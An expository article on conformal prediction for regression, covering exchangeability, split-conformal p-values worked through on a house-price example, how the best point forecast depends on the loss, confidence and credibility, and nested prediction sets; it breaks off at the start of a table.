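# Nested prediction sets in regression and what it means for them to be valid

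## Regression, exchangeable examples and the test of a candidate label

Conformal prediction is a method in statistics and machine learning that puts a margin of error around a forecast. An ordinary forecasting rule gives one number for, say, the price of a house. A conformal predictor gives a set of prices for each level of confidence, and the set grows as the level rises. Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk, of Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the method with several colleagues from the late 1990s onwards. Its main appeal is the guarantee that a 95% set misses the true price with probability at most 5%, however bad the forecasting rule is, provided that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The sets are built from a simple test, which takes one candidate price at a time and measures how badly it would fit with past cases.

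### Objects and labels

Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, start from a training set of past examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₗ, yₗ), each pairing an object x with a label y. The object is what a forecaster knows about a case in advance, and the label is what the forecaster wants to find out. For a house, the object might be its floor area, age and district, and the label its sale price. Statisticians often call the object "features" or "covariates" and the label the "response". The task is to predict the label of a new object from the training set.

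In classification the label comes from a small finite set, such as the ten digits in handwriting recognition. In regression the label can be any real number, so a forecast can be useful without being exactly right. If a house sells for 303 thousand, a forecast of 300 thousand is good, though strictly wrong. It is therefore more useful to know how far off a forecast is likely to be than whether it is exactly right. Regression also makes it impossible for a program to try every possible label in turn, as it could with ten digits.

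A point prediction is a single number given as the forecast of a label. Almost any regression method produces one, from a straight line fitted to the data to a neural network, and conformal prediction works with whichever method the user prefers.

### Exchangeable examples

Past sales are evidence about the next sale only if they are related to it. The usual way to make this precise is to assume that all examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution, which may be completely unknown. Gammerman and Vovk admit that this assumption is strong, though much weaker than the parametric models of classical statistics, which also fix the shape of the distribution.

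Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability. Random variables z₁, …, z_N are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) explains the idea with a bag of tiles. Someone writes five observed values on tiles and shakes them up in a bag. A second person looks into the bag and finds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7. These tiles have 30 distinguishable orders. If the values are exchangeable, then given these tiles each order has probability 1/30, and the chance that the last value observed was a 4 is 2/5, because two of the five tiles are 4s.

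A clerk draws 20 house sale records at random, without replacement, from a drawer of 1,000. The 20 prices are exchangeable, because every order of the same records is equally likely, but they are not independent. A record already drawn cannot be drawn again, so each draw slightly changes the odds for the next.

Suppose instead that the clerk takes 20 sales in order of date, from years in which prices rose steadily. If the prices were exchangeable and no two were equal, the last would have a probability of exactly 1/20 of being the highest. In a rising market the probability is well above 1/20, so these prices are not exchangeable. Shuffling the first 19 records makes them exchangeable with one another, but this does not help, because the twentieth, which the forecaster wants to predict, is still the latest sale and still tends to have a higher price than the others.

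Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product and the order of the factors makes no difference. Exchangeable draws need not be independent, as the drawer example shows. Shafer and Vovk give an even smaller example with two coins that land heads–tails or tails–heads with probability 0.40 each, and heads–heads or tails–tails with probability 0.10 each. Swapping the coins leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the coins are exchangeable. But they land on different faces 80% of the time, which is impossible for independent, identical coins or for any average over such pairs.

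Cases of this kind disappear as the sequence gets longer. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, concludes that the two assumptions are effectively the same for infinite sequences, since any test that rejects one rejects the other. They differ for finite sequences, and all real data sets are finite.

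It is unclear how often real data are independent and identically distributed. Vovk repeats an objection that Leibniz made in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, that causes do not stay constant and so probabilities do not either. Vovk writes that his views have changed over the years and that he is still unsure whether this assumption is the right place to start.

### Scoring the calibration set

Testing a candidate label requires a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse an example fits the others. In regression the obvious choice is the absolute residual, |y − ŷ|, the distance between the label y and the point prediction ŷ.

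These residuals come out too small if they are computed on the same examples that were used to fit the rule. Fitting pulls the rule's predictions towards the labels it is fitted to, and a flexible procedure can pull them very close. If a rule reproduces every training label exactly, its residuals on the past houses are all zero, and an error of even one thousand on a new house would look extremely unusual. The old residuals are not comparable with the new one, because the rule was fitted to the old labels but not to the new label.

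In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, got round this by splitting the past examples in two. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the past examples into a proper training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Fit the point predictor on the proper training set alone.
3. Compute the absolute residual of each calibration example. These are the calibration scores α₁, …, αₙ.
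4. For the new object, compute the point prediction ŷ. Give each candidate label y the score α(y) = |y − ŷ|.
5. Compute the p-value of the candidate:

p(y) = (number of calibration scores αᵢ with αᵢ ≥ α(y), plus 1) / (n + 1)

The p-value is the share of examples, including the new one, that fit no better than the new object does with label y. If a candidate label has a small p-value, the new house with that label would fit worse than nearly all the houses in the calibration set.

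Only the calibration examples and the new example have to be exchangeable with one another, given the fitted rule. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that the rule may come from earlier data. An estate agent could buy a pricing model fitted to sales in another city and calibrate it on local ones. If the model predicts local prices poorly, the calibration scores will be large. The agent must not let the calibration houses influence the fit.

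### A house at 300 thousand

Suppose a model predicts that a certain house will sell for 300, in thousands. The calibration set holds n = 19 other houses, and the model's absolute residuals on them, sorted, are

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24, 28, 33, 40, 60.

So the model was within 1 thousand on its best house and missed its worst by 60. Three candidate prices then get these p-values:

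| Candidate label | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | all 19 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| 315 | 15 | 8 (16, 18, 21, 24, 28, 33, 40, 60) | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| 350 | 50 | 1 (60) | 2/20 = 0.10 |

A price of 315 would be ordinary, since the model missed eight of the 19 calibration houses by more than 15. A price of 350 would make this the second-worst miss out of 20. Because the residual is absolute, 285 has the same p-value as 315, and 250 the same as 350. The p-value changes in steps. It is 0.45 for every price above 314 and up to 316, and drops to 0.40 just above 316, because the calibration residual of 16 is then smaller than the candidate's residual.

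Shafer and Vovk read this as an ordinary test of the hypothesis that the new house, with the candidate label attached, is exchangeable with the others. If the house does sell for 350, either an event with probability at most 10% has happened or the 20 houses were not exchangeable. The conformal prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the permitted probability of error.

The p-value of a price measures how consistent that price is with the calibration data, not the probability that the house will sell at that price. The label 300 has p-value 1, which means only that the calibration data give no reason to doubt it. It does not mean that the house is certain to sell for exactly 300. The p-values of 300 and 315 add up to more than 1, which the probabilities of two different outcomes cannot do.

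The "plus 1" counts the new house among the 20. Without it, a price of 400, with a score of 100, would have a p-value of 0/19, and a forecaster would have to regard that price as impossible. But when the 20 houses are exchangeable, the new one has the largest residual with probability 1/20 (leaving ties aside), so the true price would get a p-value of zero that often. With the correction, the p-value in these cases is 1/20, the smallest that 19 calibration houses can give. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that statisticians long left the same correction out of permutation tests, which compare data with random reorderings of themselves, and that omitting it can produce far more false rejections than the stated level allows.

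With more calibration examples, the steps between possible p-values are finer. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their method on a data set of Boston house prices, with 13 attributes for each object. They put 382 examples in the proper training set, 99 in the calibration set and 25 in the test set, and repeated this for 100 different splits. With 99 calibration examples, the p-values are whole percentages.

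### Other scores, and doing without the split

The test does not require the score to be an absolute residual. Squaring the residuals changes no p-value, because the p-value depends only on the order of the scores. The candidate label 315 then gets a score of 225, and the same eight calibration scores are at least that large. Other scores do change the p-values. An error of 15 thousand is more unusual for a terraced house whose neighbours all sold for nearly the same price than for a villa with no close comparison. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also tried dividing each residual by an estimate of how accurate the rule is for that object, which they got by fitting a second regression to the logarithms of the absolute residuals.

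Even an uninformative score is allowed. If every example gets the score 7, every candidate price has a p-value of 1 and the test rules out nothing. Such a test never excludes the true price, but it is useless, and choosing a score that makes the test useful takes skill.

Houses set aside for calibration cannot be used to fit the rule. The original form of conformal prediction uses all the examples for fitting. It adds the new object to the past examples with the candidate label attached, fits the rule to all of them together, and compares the new example's residual with the rest. The residuals are comparable because every label, including the candidate, is used in the fit, provided the fitting procedure ignores the order of the examples. But this requires a new fit for every candidate label, and in regression there are infinitely many. Some methods allow a shortcut. In ridge regression, for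 example, a version of least squares that keeps the coefficients small, the residuals depend on the candidate label in a simple way, so a program can find all the labels that pass without trying them one by one. For most other methods, a calibration set is the practical choice because it needs only one fit.

### Where the idea came from

Part of this is much older than machine learning. In the 1940s statisticians worked on tolerance regions, which are ranges computed from a sample that contain at least a given share of the population with a given probability. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces this work from Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 built such ranges from the sorted values of a sample, through Abraham Wald, who extended them to several variables in 1943, to John Tukey, who in 1947 allowed regions of any shape. *Conditional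 validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) describes the calibration-set method as Wilks's procedure applied to the scores instead of the raw data. Papadopoulos and colleagues thought the older work had no way to handle the high-dimensional objects typical of machine learning.

The other root is the theory of randomness that Andrei Kolmogorov began in the 1960s. Kolmogorov wanted to say when a single finite sequence of zeros and ones looks like a typical result of independent repeated trials, and he proposed that it does when it is about as hard to describe as such a sequence can be. Per Martin-Löf recast this idea in terms of statistical tests and proved that there is a universal test, which is at least as sensitive, up to a constant factor, as any other test in a very broad class. Gammerman and Vovk present conformal prediction as a workable version of an ideal procedure based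 on that test. The ideal procedure attaches each candidate label to the new object and keeps the labels for which the completed sequence still looks random. No computer can carry out the universal test, so conformal prediction instead uses a p-value computed from nonconformity scores.

Vovk became Kolmogorov's student in 1980 and worked on the difference between exchangeable and independent data in finite sequences. In the summer of 1996, he, Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik met at Royal Holloway for a series of discussions about Vapnik's support vector machines, a classification method whose fitted rule depends on only some of the training examples. According to *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), they realised there that the number of those examples could be used to make predictions with a stated confidence. Vovk, Gammerman and Vapnik published a first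 version of the method in 1998, and the 2005 book set out the general theory.

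## What a point prediction and a confidence score leave out

The pricing model in the house example gave one number, 300 thousand. When a label can take any value in a continuous range, a single predicted number has zero chance of being exactly right. It also gives no information about how far off it may be.

A model may predict a price of 300 thousand for two different houses. One is in a terrace where the model is usually right to within 5 thousand. The other is a villa with no close comparison, and errors of 60 thousand are common. A bank that lends 280 thousand against the terraced house runs little risk that the house will sell for less than the loan, but the same loan against the villa carries a substantial risk.

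A point prediction can even be a price at which no house sells. Suppose half the houses of a certain description are renovated, and the data do not record which. Renovated houses sell for 380 to 420 and the rest for 180 to 220, with prices spread evenly over each range. The mean price is 300, but no house sells for between 220 and 380. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict a price close to 300, because no other number has a lower average squared error. The root mean squared error (the square root of that average) is about 101 for a prediction of 300. It is about 142 for a prediction of 400, even though 400 is a realistic price.

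The best forecast depends on how error is measured, even when the prices and the forecaster's knowledge stay the same. The average absolute error is exactly 100 for every forecast from 220 to 380, and 105 for a forecast of 400, so it barely separates them. If a forecast counts as a success when it is within 20 thousand of the price, then 300 never succeeds, while 200 and 400 each succeed half the time. If 60% of the houses are unrenovated, the best forecast is the mean, 280, under squared error, the median, about 213, under absolute error, and 200 when counting successes within 20 thousand.

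### The best forecast depends on the loss

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for a point forecast means nothing definite until the person asking adds one of two things. One is a loss function, a rule that puts a cost on every combination of forecast and outcome. The other is a functional, meaning a particular feature of the probability distribution, such as its mean, its median or a quantile. (The 80% quantile is the value that the label stays below with probability 80%.)

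Gneiting illustrates this with a simulated asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and a variance σ² that changes from day to day. The values are very skewed, with many close to zero and a few large ones. Three people forecast them. The statistician knows σ² each day and reports the true mean, σ². The optimist always reports 5, and the pessimist always reports 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each person on four common measures, for which lower is better. The last row of the table gives the scores of someone who also knows σ² each day but reports the best number for each measure.

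| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best number for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician knows everything there is to know but does best only on squared error. The pessimist, who knows nothing, does best on absolute error, narrowly, and on error as a share of the outcome, by a wide margin. This happens because each measure has a different best forecast. The best forecast is the mean, σ², for squared error, the median, 0.455σ², for absolute error, and 2.366σ² for error as a share of the forecast. For error as a share of the outcome, it is as close to zero as possible, because the outcome is sometimes tiny and dividing by it makes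 any overestimate enormous.

So two forecasters could agree completely about the asset and still report numbers that differ by a factor of five. Someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell whether the forecasters disagree about the asset or have answered different questions. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed this problem with forecasts of profits, growth and temperature. They point out that people ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some may report means and others medians.

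Gneiting recommends either naming the loss in advance or naming the functional and scoring the forecasts with a loss that is consistent for it. A loss is consistent for a functional if reporting that functional minimizes the expected loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Some functionals have no consistent loss, including conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that gives the average financial loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In three of the four surveys of business practice that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents measured error as a share of the outcome, which favours severe underestimates.

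Naming the functional does not always determine which of two forecasters is better, because many losses are consistent for the mean and they can rank the forecasters differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) gives a way to check whether one forecaster beats another under all of these losses.

The same problem arose in a competition to forecast changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa. One of its scores added a penalty to the absolute error when the forecast and the outcome pointed in clearly opposite directions. A model that always predicted "no change" beat every model entered on that score. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explain why using a mildly skewed distribution with mean 0.167 and median 0.120. The penalty favors forecasts close to zero, so the best number to report under this score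 is only about 0.060. Reporting the mean gives an expected score of 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.216 for reporting zero. Most entrants had trained their models to predict means.

Bracher and colleagues then built a crude distribution from each country's last nine monthly death counts and took two point predictions from it, one chosen to suit the competition's score and the other the mean. The first scored an average of 0.363, better than the 0.374 for "no change", while the mean scored 0.382. On squared error the mean did better, with 0.575 against 0.662. The choice matters less in the mildly skewed example, where a forecaster who reports the mean when the measure is absolute error scores 0.195 instead of 0.192, a difference few users would notice.

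### An average error describes the model

Forecasters often publish an average error with their predictions. On the 19 calibration houses, the pricing model has a root mean squared error of 22 thousand, a mean absolute error of 16 thousand and a median absolute error of 12 thousand. Without the house it missed by 60 thousand, the root mean squared error would be 18 thousand. Clear Capital's *AVM Testing*, a glossary from a firm that sells automated house valuations, warns that the median hides a model's very large errors and is usually chosen for valuations aimed at consumers because it generally makes a model look more accurate than it is.

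Whichever average error the forecaster reports, it is the same for every house. If the root mean squared error is 5 on terraced houses and 60 on villas, and the test set has equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 43. That is more than eight times the error for terraced houses and well below the error for villas. An average error helps someone choose between two models, but it is a poor guide to the risk on a particular house.

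Some current models for tabular data, such as TabPFN, supply the missing information by outputting a whole probability distribution for each object. Yet *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) notes that the main benchmarks rank these models almost entirely by root mean squared error and similar measures. It compares models on 101 regression data sets, using both the usual scores and scores for the whole distribution. The rankings changed with the score, and some models that did well on point predictions did worse on distributions. A user who picks a model by its average error may therefore get one that is worse at describing uncertainty.

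### Confidence and credibility

In classification, two numbers can describe the uncertainty of an individual prediction. Gammerman and Vovk compute a p-value for every possible label and predict the label with the largest one. They call that largest p-value the credibility of the prediction, and one minus the second largest p-value its confidence.

They tried this on 9,298 handwritten digits, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The nonconformity scores came from a support vector machine. These are their results for three test digits:

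| True digit | Largest p-value | Second largest p-value | Prediction | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% (for 6) | 0.11% (for 1) | 6 | 99.89% | 100% |
| 6 | 1.43% (for 4) | 1.07% (for 2) | 4 | 98.93% | 1.43% |
| 9 | 100% (for 9) | 0.27% (for 1) | 9 | 99.73% | 100% |

Confidence of at least 99% means that every label except the predicted one fits badly, with a p-value of 1% or less. If the prediction is wrong, the true label is one of these. Under exchangeability, the true label has a p-value that low with probability at most 1%, so the probability of making a wrong prediction with at least 99% confidence is also at most 1%.

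The misread 6 shows why confidence is not enough. The program predicts 4 with 98.93% confidence, but 4 fits the image almost as badly as the other digits do. Gammerman and Vovk suggest that the image may be strange, perhaps unlike anything in the training set, and they expect a similarly low credibility if someone feeds the program a letter of the alphabet. They advise trusting a prediction when its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not low, say at least 5%.

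Low credibility should be rare if the examples are exchangeable. The credibility is at least the p-value of the true label, so the probability that it is 1% or lower is at most 1%. The true label of the misread digit had a p-value of only 0.38%, but up to about eight true-label p-values that low would not be surprising among 2,007 test digits.

Confidence and credibility don't show which other diagnoses remain plausible. Gammerman and Vovk also give the p-values of nine possible diagnoses for a patient with acute abdominal pain. The p-value is 80.56% for dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis, 5.72% for cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), and below 3% for each of the others. The confidence is 94.28% and the credibility 80.56%. A doctor who sees only the confidence and credibility learns that some other diagnosis is not quite excluded, but not that cholecystitis is the one to check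 for.

### Why the confidence is zero in regression

The scheme fails for house prices. The smallest of the 19 calibration residuals was 1 thousand. A candidate price of 300.5 thousand would be an error of 0.5 thousand, and all 19 residuals are at least that large, so its p-value is 20/20 = 1. Every price from 299 to 301 thousand also has a p-value of 1. The two largest p-values are therefore both 1, so the confidence is 1 − 1 = 0 and the credibility is 1.

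The same argument applies to any data in which the smallest of the n calibration residuals, m, is greater than zero. Every label within m of the point prediction ŷ has a residual no larger than any of the n calibration residuals, so its p-value is (n + 1)/(n + 1) = 1. There are infinitely many such labels, so the confidence is 0 and the credibility 1 for every object, however good or bad the model is. A larger calibration set makes m smaller, but any positive m leaves more than one label with p-value 1. Dividing the residuals by an estimate of the model's accuracy for each object, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did, makes the range of labels with p-value 1 wider for the villa than for the terraced house, but the confidence remains 0 for both.

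An exception occurs if the model predicted a calibration price exactly, so that m is zero. If it did so for one of the 19 houses, only the price 300 has p-value 1, and prices very close to it have p-value 19/20. The confidence is then 5% for every object, which is hardly more useful than 0. With truly continuous labels, such a coincidence has probability zero. Gammerman and Vovk say that confidence will "typically" be 0 in regression.

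Confidence is useful for digits because the runner-up is a different digit, and reading a 6 as a 4 sends a letter to the wrong place. In regression, the runner-up to a predicted price of 300 is a price like 300.001, which nobody needs to rule out. Credibility also fails because some price always fits perfectly. If the model predicts 300 for a houseboat, then 300 has p-value 1 even if the calibration set contains only houses, so low credibility no longer signals an unusual example as it does with digits.

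Cutting house prices into bands and treating the bands as classes would give low confidence to a house whose price is probably close to the border between two bands, however precise the forecast. In regression, Gammerman and Vovk replace the pair of numbers with sets of labels at several confidence levels.

### A standard deviation as the score

A more familiar single score is the predicted standard deviation, the square root of the expected squared distance from the mean. Unlike an average error, it can differ from one house to the next, say 5 for the terraced house and 60 for the villa. But it doesn't by itself determine how likely the price is to fall within a given range. To get a range that contains the price 95% of the time, a forecaster has to either assume something about the shape of the distribution or accept a very wide range.

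Suppose the mean is 300 and the standard deviation is 20. If prices follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality says that the probability of being at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². Setting 1/k² to 0.05 gives k = √20, or about 4.47. If the distribution has a single peak, a sharper version of the bound gives a k of about 2.98.

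| Assumption about the distribution | Standard deviations needed for 95% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96 | 261 to 339 |
| Any distribution with a single peak | 2.98 | 240 to 360 |
| Any distribution with a finite variance | 4.47 | 211 to 389 |

The range from Chebyshev's inequality is more than twice as wide as the normal one, and without further assumptions it cannot be much narrower. For example, a house might sell for 300 with probability 94%, and for about 218 or 382 with probability 3% each. The standard deviation of its price is also 20, and a range of 220 to 380 would miss the price 6% of the time.

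The houses with two clusters of prices show how the normal assumption can fail. Their mean is 300 and their standard deviation is about 101. A normal distribution would put 68% of prices within one standard deviation, from 199 to 401, but the true share is about 52%. The normal 95% range, from 103 to 497, contains every sale price but also many prices at which no house sells. Chebyshev's range is even wider, starting at −150. A set made of two separate intervals, 180 to 220 and 380 to 420, would be far more informative, but the mean and standard deviation are not enough to construct it.

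All these calculations assume that the mean and standard deviation are correct, but a model has to estimate both. American mortgage lenders have long dealt with this problem. They use automated valuation models, which often report a "forecast standard deviation" as a percentage of the house's value. In 2005 Gordon, in *Metrics Matter*, advised lenders to test this figure against recent sales that the model had not used. If the figure is 10%, about 68% of sale prices should fall within 10% of the valuation. He proposed similar checks at 1.28 standard deviations for 80% of sales and 1.65 for 90%. These percentages all assume that errors are normally distributed, but Clear Capital found that its own were not. It also warns that vendors calculate the forecast standard deviation in different ways, so 7% from one may not be comparable to 7% from another.

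Some vendors subtract the standard deviation from 100%, so that 7% becomes a "confidence score" of 93%. Readers can easily mistake this score for a probability. If the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 7% gives a 68% chance that the price is within 7% of the valuation, and about an 85% chance that it is within 10%. If the distribution of the errors is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only at least a 51% chance that the price is within 10%.

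Other vendors reported a "B" or simply "High", according to Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026), a piece in a mortgage newsletter. In April 2026 MISMO (2026), the industry's standards organisation, announced that a replacement, the Common Confidence Score, had become a final standard. The score is the probability that a valuation is within 10% of the true market value. This is an improvement because lenders can compare the score across vendors and check it, at least roughly, against sale prices. About 85% of valuations with a score of 85% should be within 10% of the true market value.

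The score describes only one width. Two valuations can both score 85% even if one is never wrong by more than 12% and the other is sometimes wrong by half. A bank that lends 80% of the valuation worries mainly about valuations that are more than 25% too high, because only those leave the house worth less than the loan. The score does not distinguish these from valuations that are 11% too high.

### Users with different losses

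A single number is enough if the forecaster knows the loss function when choosing it and every user has the same one. The best number to report is then the one with the smallest expected loss, and Gneiting shows how to find it. Users can act on that number and ignore the rest of the distribution.

*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor et al., 2024) describes a retailer who needs more than a point prediction and a confidence score. The retailer forecasts demand for an item, buys stock at a wholesale price that changes daily, and sells it at $1 a unit. An extra unit is worth buying as long as the probability of selling it exceeds its wholesale price in dollars. The best order is therefore the 80% quantile of demand when the wholesale price is 20 cents, and the 30% quantile when it is 70 cents.

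Suppose demand at one shop is always 50 units, and at another it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The mean forecast is 50 for both. At a wholesale price of 20 cents a unit, the first shop should order 50. The second should order 80, for an expected profit of $32, compared with $27.50 from ordering the mean. If the wholesale price then rises to 70 cents, the second shop would lose $8 on average by ordering 80 again. Its best order is now 30, with an expected profit of $4.50, and neither the mean nor the earlier order is enough to work that out.

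A forecaster could serve every user by publishing the whole distribution of the outcome. Gopalan and colleagues ask how much less would do. If the outcome is yes or no, the probability of yes is enough for every loss. If it is a real number between 0 and 1, the answer depends on the losses and on how close to the best decision the users want to be. For losses that change at most in proportion to the change in the outcome, coming within ε of the smallest expected loss takes about 1/ε numbers. If the losses are also convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards, about 1/ε^(2/3) are enough. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly a thousand numbers in general and a hundred for convex losses, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

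A predicted distribution is only as good as the model that produces it. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, prove that the true distribution is at least as good as any other forecast based on the same information, for every user and every loss. They also prove that there is no way to rank two wrong distributions so that all users agree. In their example, the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the other has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A user who needs the mean is better off with the first. A user who needs the average of the squared label, which is truly 1, is better off with the second, which gives 2 where the first gives 4. Forecasters usually don't know the true distribution, so they cannot count on having the better forecast for everyone.

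## Families of nested prediction sets

A set of labels is more informative than a single number and easier to get right than a whole distribution. The sets that Gammerman and Vovk use in regression form a family, with one set for each confidence level. Someone who can accept one error in five forecasts uses a smaller set than someone who can accept only one in a hundred.

### What a confidence predictor is

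The prediction set Γ^ε contains the labels that the forecaster considers possible at confidence level 1 − ε. The error level ε is the permitted probability that the set misses the true label. A confidence predictor is a function that takes a training set, a new object and any ε strictly between 0 and 1, and returns a set Γ^ε. Its sets have to be nested:

Γ^ε₁ ⊆ Γ^ε₂ whenever ε₁ ≥ ε₂

In a nested family, raising the confidence level can add labels to the prediction set or leave it unchanged, but cannot remove any. The 95% set therefore contains every label in the 80% set.

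This definition does not require the sets to predict well. A rule that answers "299 to 301" for every house at every level predicts terribly but is still a confidence predictor. Validity, meaning that Γ^ε misses the true label with probability at most ε for each ε, is a separate condition. *Conformal Prediction* (Zeni, Fontana and Vantini, 2020) makes the same distinction. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström, 2024) points out that many ordinary methods are confidence predictors. For example, the textbook intervals around a least-squares line are nested even when the errors are not normal and the intervals are therefore not valid.

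Gammerman and Vovk suggest the levels 80%, 95% and 99%, and call the three sets the casual, the confident and the highly confident prediction. They illustrate the sets with a label that is a point in a rectangle. The casual prediction is a small patch that locates the label well, but it is wrong with probability 20%. The confident prediction is much bigger. The highly confident one is bigger still and includes a second patch in a completely different part of the rectangle. Someone who looked only at the casual prediction would not know that the label could be in the second patch.

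### The family for the house

The conformal prediction set at error level ε contains every label whose p-value exceeds ε. Take again the house with a predicted price of 300 thousand and the 19 calibration residuals, of which the largest are 28, 33, 40 and 60. At ε = 0.10 a price needs a p-value above 2/20, so at least two calibration residuals must be as large as its own. The second largest residual is 40, so the 90% set contains every price within 40 of the prediction. The other levels work in the same way:

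| Confidence level | ε | Calibration residuals that must be at least as large | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 10 | [288, 312] |
| 80% | 0.20 | 4 | [272, 328] |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2 | [260, 340] |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1 | [240, 360] |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0 | the whole line |

A shortcut for finding the half-width of the interval from n calibration scores is to take the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up. For 80%, this is the 16th smallest of the 19 residuals, which is 28. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 residuals. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression*, handle such cases by adding an infinite score to the list. The 20th smallest score is then infinity, and the set is the whole line.

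With 19 calibration houses, no p-value can be below 1/20, so the 99% set includes every price and is useless. To exclude any label at error level ε, the forecaster needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples, which is 19 for a 95% set, 99 for a 99% set and 999 for a 99.9% set. A better pricing model would not help, because 19 houses contain very little evidence about errors that happen once in a hundred sales. To get a finite 99% set, the forecaster has to find 80 more houses or assume something about the distribution of the errors.

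The family contains only 20 different sets, which widen from [299, 301] to [240, 360] and then to the whole line. A request for 91% confidence already gives [240, 360]. The family contains exactly the same information as the p-values. For example, the price 315 has a p-value of 0.45, so it belongs to every set with a confidence level above 55% and to no other. If the house sells for 350, the price is outside the 50%, 80% and 90% sets but inside the 95% set. Because the sets are nested, a price outside the set at one level is also outside the set at every lower level.

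How fast the sets grow as the confidence level rises depends on the nonconformity score. Shafer and Vovk predict the petal width of an iris (actually 1.4) from the length of its sepal, using 24 other irises. Each p-value is a multiple of 1/25, so they use the 96% and 92% levels. One score compares each plant's petal width with that of the plant whose sepal is closest in length. It gives [0.8, 2.3] at 96% and [1.2, 1.9] at 92%. Another score, the distance from a least-squares line, gives [1.0, 2.4] and [1.0, 2.3]. Lowering the level from 96% to 92% cuts the length of the first interval by about half and hardly changes the second. The first shrinks so much because the largest nearest-neighbour score among the 24 other plants is 0.75 and the next is only 0.40.

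### Sets from scores and scores from sets

The house example starts with a score and ends with sets. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2021), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, go the other way:

1. Use the proper training set to choose, for each object x, a family of sets F_t(x) that grows with the index t.
2. For each calibration example, find the smallest t whose set contains the label. This t is the example's score.
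3. For a new object, output the set whose index is the k-th smallest score, with k as above.

For the house, F_t could be the interval from 300 − t to 300 + t. The smallest such interval that contains 315 has t = 15, which is the absolute residual of 315. So this family gives the same score as before.

Any nonconformity score defines a family of nested sets. Let F_t(x) be the set of all labels with a score of at most t. The smallest t whose set contains a given label is that label's score, so the score and the family determine each other. Gupta and colleagues find it more natural to start from the sets, because people have better intuitions about what shape a prediction should have than about formulas for nonconformity.

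Calibration matches each confidence level to a value of the index t, which is not itself a confidence level. For the house, 80% corresponds to t = 28 and 90% to t = 40. Renumbering the sets, for instance by t² instead of t, doesn't change which set is chosen at each level, just as squaring the residuals changed no p-value.

Step 3 works only if the sets are nested, because it treats every calibration example with a score of at most t as one whose label is in F_t. Suppose a label first appeared in F₁₀ but was missing from F₂₀. Its score would be 10, so the procedure would count it as covered by F₂₀, and the forecaster would overestimate how many labels F₂₀ contains.

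Calibration selects a member of the family but does not change the shapes available. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) shows that, for a given fitted model, the selected set is close in size to the smallest one in the family with the required coverage, and that the gap vanishes as the calibration set grows. Any reduction in size beyond that gap has to come from a better family.

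Shafer and Vovk extend the link between sets and scores by considering any predictor that ignores the order of past examples, has nested sets and is valid for all exchangeable data. They score each example by the highest confidence level at which the predictor excludes it, given the other examples. The conformal sets built from this score are never larger than the original sets.

To prove this, take 20 examples, one of them the new object with a candidate label, and predict each from the other 19. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the new one, so if the original predictor is valid, its 90% sets can miss at most two of them. Suppose the original 90% set excludes the candidate but the conformal 90% set keeps it. Then more than two of the 20 examples have scores at least as high as the candidate's. Because the original sets are nested, the original predictor also excludes all of these examples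 at 90%, which contradicts the limit of two misses.

### Intervals of different widths

Most of the methods now in use for regression differ in the family they start from. Here ŷ is the point prediction and the other quantities are also estimates from the proper training set:

| Family | Set with index t | Score of a label y |
|---|---|---|
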